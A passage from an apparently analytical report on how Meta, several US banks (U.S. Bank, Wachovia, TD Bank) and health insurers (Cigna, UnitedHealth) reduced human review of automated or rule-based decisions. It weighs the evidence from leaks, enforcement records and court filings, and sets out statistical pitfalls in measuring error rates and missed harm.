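In November the *Guardian* published interviews with Meta employees. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Employees also complained that the AI removed legitimate posts and had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One found it hard to reach anyone who could fix a mistake, even with contacts inside the company (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). If that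 is typical, users can still appeal, but their cases may not be reviewed by a person with the time and authority to change the outcome.

Repro Uncensored, an outside monitoring group, also recorded more account takedowns on Meta's platforms, with 210 in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold. But the group can record only the cases it hears about, and it may have become better known. The counts also don't show how many takedowns were wrong or whether AI made the decisions.

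### Savings or better decisions

The *Financial Times*'s sources attributed the change to cost, saying that it could save Meta billions of dollars a year and that the company wanted to use the savings to help fund its AI investments. One insider warned that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a rapid rollout, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Internal critics also said Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance. Meta rejected this criticism.

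Meta denies that saving money is the aim and says language models now do the job better. The Ukrainian news site Економічна правда reports in *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* that in preliminary tests since March, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Meta had also reported that in one test, AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and that another system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

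The two explanations are compatible. Better models let a company automate more cases, and the prospect of savings can push it to do so before it has enough evidence. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, wrote that the plan could bring major benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to horrific material, if it met its goals. But Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also warned in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan carried risks.

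The schedule is some evidence that pressure affected the pace. In March Meta promised a careful, phased transition over several years, yet by June half of the review requests had gone. Models improve quickly, so the company may have had good reason to speed up, but it would need test results for each kind of case it handed over. Along the way, Meta also told staff to switch moderation from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, according to heise, and results for one model don't establish how well another will do.

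Neither the insiders nor Meta is neutral. Unhappy employees are more likely to talk to a journalist than contented ones, and people in a shrinking team see its failures more clearly than the AI's successes elsewhere. They are well placed to report that teams disappeared or that nobody answers appeals, but less well placed to estimate an error rate across billions of posts. Meta has the data to make that estimate, but it chose which tests to run and which results to publish, and it has a financial interest in good results. The most reliable claim is therefore that AI is replacing human review on a large scale, since both the insiders and Meta say so.

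### What 13%, 10% and 91% leave out

"13% fewer mistakes" is relative to how many mistakes people make. If reviewers get 10% of cases wrong, the models get 8.7% wrong. If reviewers get 30% wrong, the models get about 26% wrong. The 10% gain in violations found is also relative. If reviewers catch 50 of every 100 violations, the models replacing them would catch 55 and miss 45.

Both figures are also averages. Suppose reviewers get 10% of cases wrong in every language, while a model gets 7% wrong in the languages that make up 80% of the work and 15.5% wrong in the rest. The model's average is 8.7%, so Meta could correctly report 13% fewer mistakes, although users of those other languages would see 55% more. Employees' complaints about languages other than English could therefore be accurate without contradicting Meta's tests. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people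 online, but that figure doesn't measure their accuracy in each language.

In March, Meta promised to switch to AI review only where AI did better in all tests, which is stricter than requiring it to do better on average. Results broken down by language and type of violation could show whether Meta kept that promise. When the *Guardian* asked in November, Meta gave the same 13% and 10% as in June and attributed them to its "latest tests". Either the results had not changed in five months or Meta had not updated the figures.

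Meta also publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of removed posts, and that sometimes two people label the same post and a third settles disagreements. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

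The share of removals that were wrong barely changed on Facebook, but on Instagram it fell from almost 13% to about 8%, a considerable improvement if the samples are comparable. But the figures combine decisions by people and by machines, so they don't show whether AI was responsible. They also leave out every violation that stayed up. A platform can lower its share of wrong removals by removing only the most obvious violations, and Meta's higher thresholds in 2025 were bound to have this effect to some extent.

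Spam dominates Meta's average precision across violation types. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. If Meta removed 300 million pieces of spam and 10 million for violence and incitement, a fall in precision on violence and incitement from 90% to 50% would lower precision across the two by only 1.3 percentage points. To count wrongful removals accurately, Meta measures precision separately for each type of violation and then adds up the results.

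Even when precision is high, the number of wrongful removals is large. Meta counted at least 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025, according to Particle News' *Meta reports 90% drop in enforcement mistakes*. Software can also repeat the same mistake many times in quick succession. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

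### When AI also measures the violations

Precision doesn't measure missed harm, so Meta relies on "prevalence", the estimated share of all content views that were of violating content. Reviewers label a sample of what people saw, including posts that nobody had reported or detected, which is why Facebook (2019) preferred prevalence to a count of removals. Prevalence is the closest measure Meta publishes of what its systems miss. Some harms have no prevalence figure, and Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it could not provide one for misinformation.

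In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would also help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Prevalence figures were already hard to compare over time. The table shows the figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook, with the reasons Meta gave for each change.

| Period | Share of views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | More such posts, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
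| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how people label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The published share tripled in a year and a half. Changes in enforcement, labeling and world events all contributed, and an outsider can't tell how much of the increase was due to each.

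AI labels add another source of uncertainty, because the model that measures violations may miss the same ones as the model that removes them. Suppose a sample of 100,000 views contains 200 violations, a prevalence of 0.20%. If 50 of them use slang that neither model recognizes, the removal model leaves those posts up and the measurement model labels them harmless. Measured prevalence is then 0.15%. A switch from human to AI labels would look like a 25% fall in harmful views, even though users saw the same posts.

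The measuring model can also flag harmless views by mistake. If it does this for one in a thousand of them, it adds about 100 false violations to the 200 real ones. A model that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore still give a badly wrong estimate of something this rare.

The results for nudity and sexual activity show how hard it can be to judge the effect of AI. Prevalence on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026, and Meta credited language models with closing gaps in enforcement. That may well be true, but a change in how reviewers labeled samples had recently raised Instagram's figure for the same type of content by about as much, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. If AI helped to label the mid-2026 samples, some of Facebook's improvement could come from the new labels.

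AI labeling is faster and cheaper than human labeling, so a platform can measure more often and notice new kinds of harm sooner. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses a language model to label sampled content and checks its labels against a reference set of trusted answers. Meta could run a similar check by having people and AI label the same samples for several reporting periods and publishing both results. It would need to keep enough skilled reviewers to produce the human labels.

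### The threshold for banning a scam advertiser

Meta's treatment of suspected scammers shows how money can affect a threshold. Internal documents that Reuters obtained in 2025 show that Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that they were committing fraud. If an advertiser fell short of 95% but still looked like a probable scammer, Meta charged it more for ads, in what the company called "penalty bids". The Reuters articles appear in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

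By Chow's reasoning, an operator that requires 95% certainty before banning an advertiser treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as leaving a fraudster in business (95 ÷ 5). One reason for a high threshold is that a ban can ruin an honest company. But a fraudster just below the threshold also keeps paying Meta, while the people who fall for the ads bear the losses. A deferral system would send such a case to a person, but the surcharge let Meta avoid both the review and the ban.

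According to the documents, Meta also limited how much revenue it would lose to enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Meta estimated that just the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. Even if the team had used its whole allowance on those ads, it could have eliminated less than 4% of that revenue. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, so leaving the ads up would still have been profitable.

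Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents gave a "selective view" and that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Another of the documents gives this some support. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, far more than 0.15%, although honest advertisers would presumably have bought some of the freed space. Stone also called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a corrected one. He said that in tests after the surcharges began, scam reports fell and ad revenue fell slightly.

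These documents are stronger evidence of motive than the later interviews because staff wrote them for internal use. They show that a team had to weigh enforcement against revenue, with a threshold that let many probable scammers keep operating, but they don't show that Meta cut human review to save wages. Meta has since expanded its checks on advertisers' identities. It wants verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March, according to BroBible's *Meta Announces Removal Of 11M Facebook And Instagram Scam Accounts*.

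Meta's experience with advertisers in China suggests what stricter enforcement could achieve. In 2024, scams and other banned ads made up about 19% of the company's revenue there. A special team with stronger enforcement tools cut this to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. According to the documents, the team had paused its work after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Stone replied that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had ordered staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

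## Bank enforcement records and merchant surveys on suspicious transactions

Banks also have internal documents in which staff discuss how many suspicious cases they can afford to pursue. Prosecutors and regulators can obtain these documents, and in the two most fully documented US cases the banks admitted the facts. Bank records are therefore better evidence of what managers knew and why they acted than leaks or interviews are.

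The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to monitor their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Software flags unusual activity with an "alert". An investigator looks into the alert, and the bank files a suspicious activity report if there seems to be no innocent explanation. People review the cases above the alert threshold, so raising it reduces human review.

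### A monthly quota of alerts at U.S. Bank

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the country, had over $340 billion in assets in 2012 and about 30 people to investigate alerts. When its parent company settled criminal charges in 2018, it accepted the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* as true. According to this document, the bank began using a commercial monitoring program called SearchSpace in 2004. One part, the "Security Blanket", scored each transaction every month by how unusual it was for that customer. The other part was a set of "queries", rules for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity.

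On the software vendor's advice, U.S. Bank set the Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts each month, rather than one for every transaction above a chosen risk level. The bank cut the quota from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. In internal memos, it typically explained the cuts as a way to concentrate on queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That would justify moving investigators from one queue to another, but the bank had only 22 queries and also capped the six that usually raised the most alerts.

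For several queries about wire transfers, staff used what they called "triage" to choose which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 these queries flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates. Investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them, or less than 0.2%.

Another rule stopped queries from raising a new alert on any account that had raised one in the past 90 days, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). Such a rule can save investigators from reading about the same transaction twice, but this one also blocked alerts about new activity, however suspicious, even if the earlier alert had led to a report. A limited review of three queries in 2013 found that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

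The bank's staff knew that staffing levels were keeping the limits low. According to the Department of Justice, an internal document described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels" as early as 2005 and called this a risk. In December 2009 the officer in charge of the anti-money-laundering program wrote to the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". The officer projected that suspicious activity reports would be 47% higher that year than in 2007 and inquiries from law enforcement 123% higher, while staff had grown by only 15.6%. The officer asked for a meeting about hiring, got no answer, and asked again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

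In July 2010, employees proposed a database that would raise an alert whenever the bank received a subpoena or other legal demand about a customer. They expected 340 alerts a month. The same officer who had asked for more staff replied that this was "not practical to take on" until there were people to do the work. The bank didn't adopt the proposal at that time, nor a narrower one limited to grand jury subpoenas.

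A new officer took over in 2012 and ordered an end to the Security Blanket quota. In February 2013 staff replaced it with fixed score thresholds chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly number then ranged from 380 to 610. The number of investigators still determined where the thresholds were set. A regulator who checks only whether an operator uses a risk score could easily miss this.

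### What the below-threshold tests found

From at least 2007, U.S. Bank ran below-threshold tests on several queries. Staff sampled alerts that fell just below the threshold for investigation and had investigators review them as if they had met it. If many of these alerts led to suspicious activity reports, the threshold was too high.

The method avoids the selective-labels problem for a small group of cases because it produces answers the bank would not otherwise have. It also costs little, since the cases nearest the threshold are the ones an operator would review next if it had more staff. The table compares the bank's tests with two later checks. An outside consultant carried out the first. The second was the "look-back", in which the bank reanalyzed old transactions under a 2015 agreement with its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

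| Check | Cases reviewed | Suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Tests up to October 2009 | 47 | 17 (36%) |
| Tests in the year to November 2011 | Samples from four queries | 30–80%, averaging 50% |
| Consultant's sample, about 2014 | 68 | 26 (38%) |
| Look-back | 24,179 alerts | 2,121 reports (9%) |

The officer's memo gives the 2009 rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The other three rows show the number of reports filed, while the consultant used a looser standard and counted accounts that were "productive or potentially productive".

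The first two rows estimate how often the bank missed suspicious activity among the cases it came closest to reviewing. At a rate of 50%, two more reviews would have produced about one more report. These estimates don't apply to all transactions below the threshold, most of which were presumably innocent. The look-back covered far more cases, including some that the bank had missed for other reasons, and only about 9% of alerts led to a report. This fits the expected diminishing returns from more review.

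A suspicious activity report does not prove a crime, and investigators may file one when in doubt because the law penalizes a bank for failing to report. But U.S. Bank could hardly dismiss the results as an outsider's opinion, because they came from its own investigators applying its usual standard.

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but didn't have the staff to investigate more alerts. In April 2012 the bank ended the tests and kept the caps.

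### Hiding the limits from the regulator

The committee's minutes recorded a different reason for stopping, which was that a "majority" of the suspicious customers below the threshold would later rise above it, so investigators would reach them in time. An employee had suggested this argument after looking at a small sample in which fewer than half had done so, and it did not account for how long the bank would take to notice the others. The employee who wrote the minutes knew that the main reason was the high rate of suspicious activity below the threshold, which the bank lacked the staff to address, but left this out partly because the OCC could ask to see the minutes.

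The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials not to fit monitoring to the size of the staff. During the OCC's reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave it documents containing monthly alert targets, the number of query alerts staff were working on, and results of the below-threshold tests. However, officials did not disclose that staffing determined the limits, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts.

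In 2013 new managers prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the caps as "manipulation of system output" and warned of missed reports. The chief compliance officer removed the references to caps and added more positive information. The officer who had pleaded for staff in 2009 later told another senior manager that the program was an effort to use "smoke and mirrors" on the OCC.

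The early part of this history looks like Rasmussen's gradual migration. A vendor recommended a default setting, the bank lowered the quota in several steps, and each step had a plausible explanation on file. But by the end of 2009, the officer in charge had warned of the danger in writing, citing test results, so gradual migration is a poor explanation for what followed.

### Late reports, penalties and a fined executive

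The look-back shows some of what the bank had missed. FinCEN attributes 1,528 late reports, covering over $318 million in suspicious transactions, to alert suppression alone. The total of 2,121 reports also includes reports on high-risk customers whom the bank had failed to monitor properly, and on money transfers made at its branches by people without an account.

Each look-back examined only six months of transactions, but the caps had lasted for years, so the total number of missed reports must have been higher. Scaling up the six-month figure would not give a reliable total, because transaction volume, the thresholds and the bank's customers all changed.

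In February 2018 the bank and its parent agreed to pay $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). Of that, $528 million was to settle with the Department of Justice (including $75 million for the OCC), $70 million was for FinCEN, and $15 million was for the Federal Reserve. FinCEN's full penalty was $185 million, but the agency counted $115 million of the Justice Department's settlement toward that amount. The alert caps account for only part of the $613 million, because the settlement also covered the bank's failure to report in time a longtime customer who had used it to launder more than $2 billion from illegal payday lending.

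FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring system inadequate. Fines on individuals matter because shareholders bear most of a penalty on the company, while the managers who held down the budget may have left.

A rough calculation suggests how the caps could have looked worthwhile, though no document shows that managers made one. The bank later increased the number of employees whose work includes investigating alerts to 228, about 200 more than before. Assuming each would have cost $100,000 a year, doing without them saved $20 million a year, or $100 million over five years. That saving would exceed the expected penalty only if the chance of paying the $613 million was below about one in six. The bank also spent more than $200 million on improvements afterwards, which makes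 the caps look less worthwhile.

### Wachovia's earlier caps

U.S. Bank could have learned from Wachovia, another large bank, which FinCEN had publicly penalized for a similar practice. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010), Wachovia adjusted its software to keep alerts about foreign banks at around 300 a month, the number its staff could handle. Alerts covered an average of 1,400 transactions each, and sometimes as many as 30,000. A second system, which monitored these banks' wire transfers, at times raised as few as 80 alerts a month from more than six million transfers. After Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, the number of wire alerts fluctuated and sometimes exceeded 500.

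A steady number of alerts is therefore a warning sign. Criminal activity varies from month to month, so if the count barely changes while the bank's business does, it probably reflects the number of reviewers. An outsider could look for this pattern without access to customer records.

Wachovia also reviewed alerts less thoroughly. In 2008 a team cleared a backlog of about 5,000 cash transaction alerts without referring any for further investigation. When reviewers later examined 100 of these alerts, they found signs of suspicious activity in 85. Wachovia neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's findings.

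### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth-largest US bank, pleaded guilty in October 2024. It kept most transactions out of its monitoring software rather than capping the alerts. Executives expected every department's budget, including the anti-money-laundering department's, to stay the same from year to year, which they called a "flat cost paradigm". According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD admitted, the anti-money-laundering department spent less on its US program in 2021 than in 2018, while the bank's profits rose by about 26%.

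From 2018 to April 2024, the software did not screen 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, a total of $18.3 trillion. It left out most checks and nearly all domestic electronic transfers between banks. Many of these payments were low-risk, so the figures overstate how much suspicious activity went unseen. But employees repeatedly proposed ways to close the gap, and managers rejected the proposals.

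TD also kept its old rules as its business changed. It added the payment service Zelle to two existing rules, which raised an alert only if a customer received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. Because the bank limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in 30 days, investigators would see almost no cases, but TD could still tell the OCC that it monitored Zelle.

TD made few changes to its rules, and almost all were meant to reduce the number of alerts and the cost of reviewing them. It removed at least nine rules and, according to the Justice Department, added none between 2014 and late 2022. FinCEN dates a dozen new rules to 2013–2015, so TD may have stopped adding rules a little later. In 2016, the bank shelved a project to monitor high-risk customers more closely for lack of resources, and it shelved the project again in 2017, partly because of cost.

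TD's executives also knew that another bank had settled with the Justice Department in February 2018. The settlement matches U.S. Bank's in date and substance. Afterward, a TD executive told an oversight committee that the other bank had "either ignored or discontinued" its below-threshold tests, and assured the committee that TD did a lot of such testing for each of its rules. In fact, TD had effectively stopped by the beginning of that year. From 2018 to 2022 it tested only one of about 40 rules, despite the other bank's large penalty.

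Alerts that did reach people could wait a long time. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a backlog of over 70,000 alerts in 2018. The next year, a senior executive called the lack of resources "really concerning". The global head of the anti-money-laundering program responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". TD later hired more staff and paid overtime, and had the backlog under control by 2020.

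Clearing those alerts produced more requests to close suspicious accounts, and TD had too few people to handle them. For a time, one employee reviewed all such requests for retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion. An operator that counts only cases awaiting a first review can therefore miss later delays. TD admitted only the parts of FinCEN's version of events that also appear in its guilty plea, so the evidence for the backlogs is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the monitoring gaps.

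TD's managers blamed old technology for the lack of new rules, and the bank did have serious software problems. FinCEN considered underinvestment and poor planning root causes of those problems. The old technology could also have worsened the effects of cost-cutting, since rules that are harder to write cost more. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory helps explain why managers accepted the flat budget. Both the global head and the officer in charge of the US program listed working within it as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. They could easily show their superiors that spending had not risen, but not how much money laundering the bank had missed.

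Three criminal networks moved about $671 million through TD. The leader of one network, who had tried many banks, said TD's policies were by far the most permissive. TD's penalties from all agencies totaled $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal (2024).

### Software that closes alerts by itself

A case from 2026 is closer to modern automated decision-making. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes an OCC order against a bank whose payments business had grown significantly since 2020. The bank's automated triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including some that should have gone to further review. The OCC also criticized the bank's staffing and independent testing.

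Closing most alerts automatically can be acceptable if most are false alarms that software can reliably recognize. But a bank can't know whether the software recognized them correctly without checking the closed alerts, so weak testing is a more serious failing than the high percentage of alerts closed automatically.

Bank of America's case partly resembles U.S. Bank's. The OCC (2024) found that Bank of America had not set appropriate thresholds for escalating alerts to investigations or provided enough resources for those investigations. In October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against the bank, which admitted to violations in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026). According to Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, Treasury accused the bank of putting revenue first while keeping compliance resources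 to a minimum. The bank replied that it had invested billions in compliance. Cost pressure could explain both the poor thresholds and the shortage of investigators, but the two problems could also have separate causes.

Other recent penalties show why failures to report should not all be attributed to cost-cutting. UBS's US brokerage failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency transfers over four years, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. FinCEN traced many of the problems to poor data management, which nobody inside the company took responsibility for. Law360's *Amex Fined $350M Over Anti-Money Laundering Lapses* reports that American Express was fined over failures involving $13 billion in potentially illicit activity, but the size of a fine is weak evidence of whether staffing determined the thresholds.

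### Cases that nobody decided

These banks mostly used fixed rules, and even U.S. Bank's Security Blanket measured only how unusual a transaction was. Neither method estimated the probability that a decision was correct. When a transaction fell outside the quota, the bank took no further action, although the software had not classified the transaction as legitimate, and the money moved as it would have anyway.

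U.S. Bank had no model to take over from its investigators, so cutting review brought no compensating gain in accuracy. In a content moderation or claims system, a model may handle the cases that no longer go to people after a threshold is loosened, and may handle them well. The bank cases are therefore strong evidence that staffing can determine how many cases people see, but weak evidence about how many errors a good model would make on the same cases.

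The banks also had unusually little to lose from each error until a regulator intervened. Money laundering harms the victims of the underlying crime and the public, while the bank keeps the customer and any fees. The banks were in a similar position to the operator in the example, who lost so little from errors that human review disappeared.

### Why enforcement records can't show how common this is

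Enforcement records are good evidence of how and why a bank limited review, because they contain dated memos, test results and minutes, and often show who knew what. The U.S. Bank records show the entire sequence. The bank had too few staff, so it capped review. The cap led to missed reports, and after evidence of those missed reports appeared, the bank ended the tests.

Enforcement records can't show what share of banks cap alerts, because regulators look where they already suspect a problem and publish the cases in which they find one. Banks that hired enough investigators, or lowered their thresholds after a bad test, leave no comparable public record, and neither do banks that capped alerts and were never caught.

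Whether regulators discover caps on review can depend on chance. At U.S. Bank, a new OCC examiner who had once worked there found signs of the caps in early 2014, about ten years after the first quota. If the bank had kept its previous examiner, it might have hidden the caps for longer. A rise in the number of penalties could mean that more banks are cutting review, that regulators are looking harder, or that old cases are reaching settlement.

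In a settlement, prosecutors select facts that support the charges, and the bank may accept their wording to avoid a trial. The quotations and test results are still valuable, but a settlement may leave out times when managers approved a request for staff or lowered a threshold. To estimate how common the practice is, a regulator would have to pick banks at random and compare several years of alert counts, staffing and below-threshold tests at each.

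### What surveys of online merchants can add

Surveys of online merchants can cover many companies, including those that have done nothing wrong. Payment companies and trade groups regularly ask merchants what share of their orders they review by hand. Cybersource, a payment company owned by Visa, has run such surveys for many years.

The average rate of human review in merchant surveys can fall even if no merchant reviews a smaller share of its orders, because the mix of merchants who answer can change. Suppose a survey covers 100 small shops that review 30% of their orders and 100 large retailers that review 10%. The average is 20%. If next year's survey covers 50 of the small shops and 150 large retailers with the same review rates, the average falls to 15%. A survey that follows the same merchants from year to year can separate a real decline from a change in who answered.

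Survey averages also depend on how the question is worded, because they may leave out merchants that review no orders. If half of the merchants stopped reviewing orders and the rest carried on as before, the average among those still reviewing could stay the same even though far fewer orders would reach a person.

Sponsors may also have an interest in the results. A company that sells automated fraud screening benefits if merchants come to see manual review as slow and old-fashioned. This can influence which questions it asks and which results it advertises, even if its figures are accurate. Its own customers may be more likely than other merchants to respond.

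A real decline in manual review would not be enough to establish coverage creep. Merchants may have better models, and in the simulated fraud teams, reviewing a fifth of applications worked almost as well as reviewing half. Merchants also have a stronger reason than banks to keep reviews that pay for themselves, because they often bear the loss when a fraudulent order goes through. Judging a decline would require knowing how many of the orders no longer reviewed by people were fraudulent and how many honest customers the system refused. Chargebacks provide part of the fraud count. To estimate how many honest customers were refused, a merchant would have to accept some of the orders it normally refuses or have people investigate a random sample of them.

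## Investigations of automated insurance and benefit claims

When U.S. Bank capped its alerts, nobody looked at the transactions that fell outside the cap. But many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In those states, a doctor is formally responsible for every such denial, even if the doctor reads little of the file.

### Cigna's batch denials

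In 2023 the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a system at the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compares claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for particular illnesses, and passes any that don't match to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna. Former employees said that these doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that it "takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

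According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

An ordinary denial took much more work, because a nurse screened the claim and a medical director reviewed it, which could cost a few hundred dollars. For cheap tests, Cigna had found it less expensive to pay claims without review. PxDx made it worthwhile to deny them. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. The saving was about $135 per denial, so Cigna would probably have lost money if each denial had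 needed an ordinary review.

PxDx removed the work that used to go into a denial. It did not take nerve-test claims away from human reviewers, because nobody had been reviewing them. Doctors signed every medical denial under both the ordinary route and PxDx, so a regulator who checked only the share signed by a doctor would have seen no difference. A constant deferral rate can therefore hide the loss of effective review.

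No published figure shows how many PxDx denials were wrong. Many may have been right, since a simple rule can identify a test that a health plan doesn't cover for a given diagnosis. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and nobody would look again at the other 285,000. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

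Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". The company said that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that doctors could not reject claims without examining them, and that nobody was denied care, since the reviews took place after treatment. Ron Howrigon, a former executive, doubted that the system was meant to speed up payment, because Cigna had been paying these claims before.

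Patients have sued Cigna, and a federal court in California let part of their case go ahead in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 it had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) by the two sides, who were coordinating witness interviews with a second class action in Connecticut. Neither court has decided whether the reviews were adequate.

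### nH Predict and the 1% target

UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, had far more staff working on the cases in its best-known dispute. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. (Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the company renamed naviHealth in 2024.) A program called nH Predict compares each patient with six million earlier patients and predicts how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

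UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two levels of human review. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve a stay but can't deny one. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is medically necessary, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case individually.

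Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that show how naviHealth measured the coordinators. In 2022 coordinators were supposed to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days that nH Predict projected, and in 2023 the target became less than 1%. The target applied to a coordinator's patients as a group, so if the program projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101. If one patient needed ten extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of nine days early.

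Former employees told STAT that missing the target could cost them their jobs. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said she was fired partly for missing it and partly for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Another coordinator, who had 27 patients and as many as 40 in one recent week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly. Coordinators could still ask for a longer stay, but those interviewed said the doctors refused most requests. When staff complained in 2021 about one doctor's denials, a supervisor said the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

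UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It said that doctors made every denial under Medicare's criteria, and that the 1% target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients. A naviHealth manager said the company trained its doctors to read every document and was unaware of complaints about a doctor who didn't read the reports.

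The documents are good evidence that the target existed and became stricter. The evidence of how it affected decisions is weaker because it comes from a handful of former employees and a few internal messages. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would still predict problems with such a target, because an employer can easily count the days a patient stays but can't easily measure whether the patient was ready to go home. Several of the former employees thought nH Predict was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

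Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. Most of their state-law claims failed, but two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth had told members that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the coordinators and doctors (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The judge did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage. The court later gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence for a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

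### Denials of care after a hospital stay

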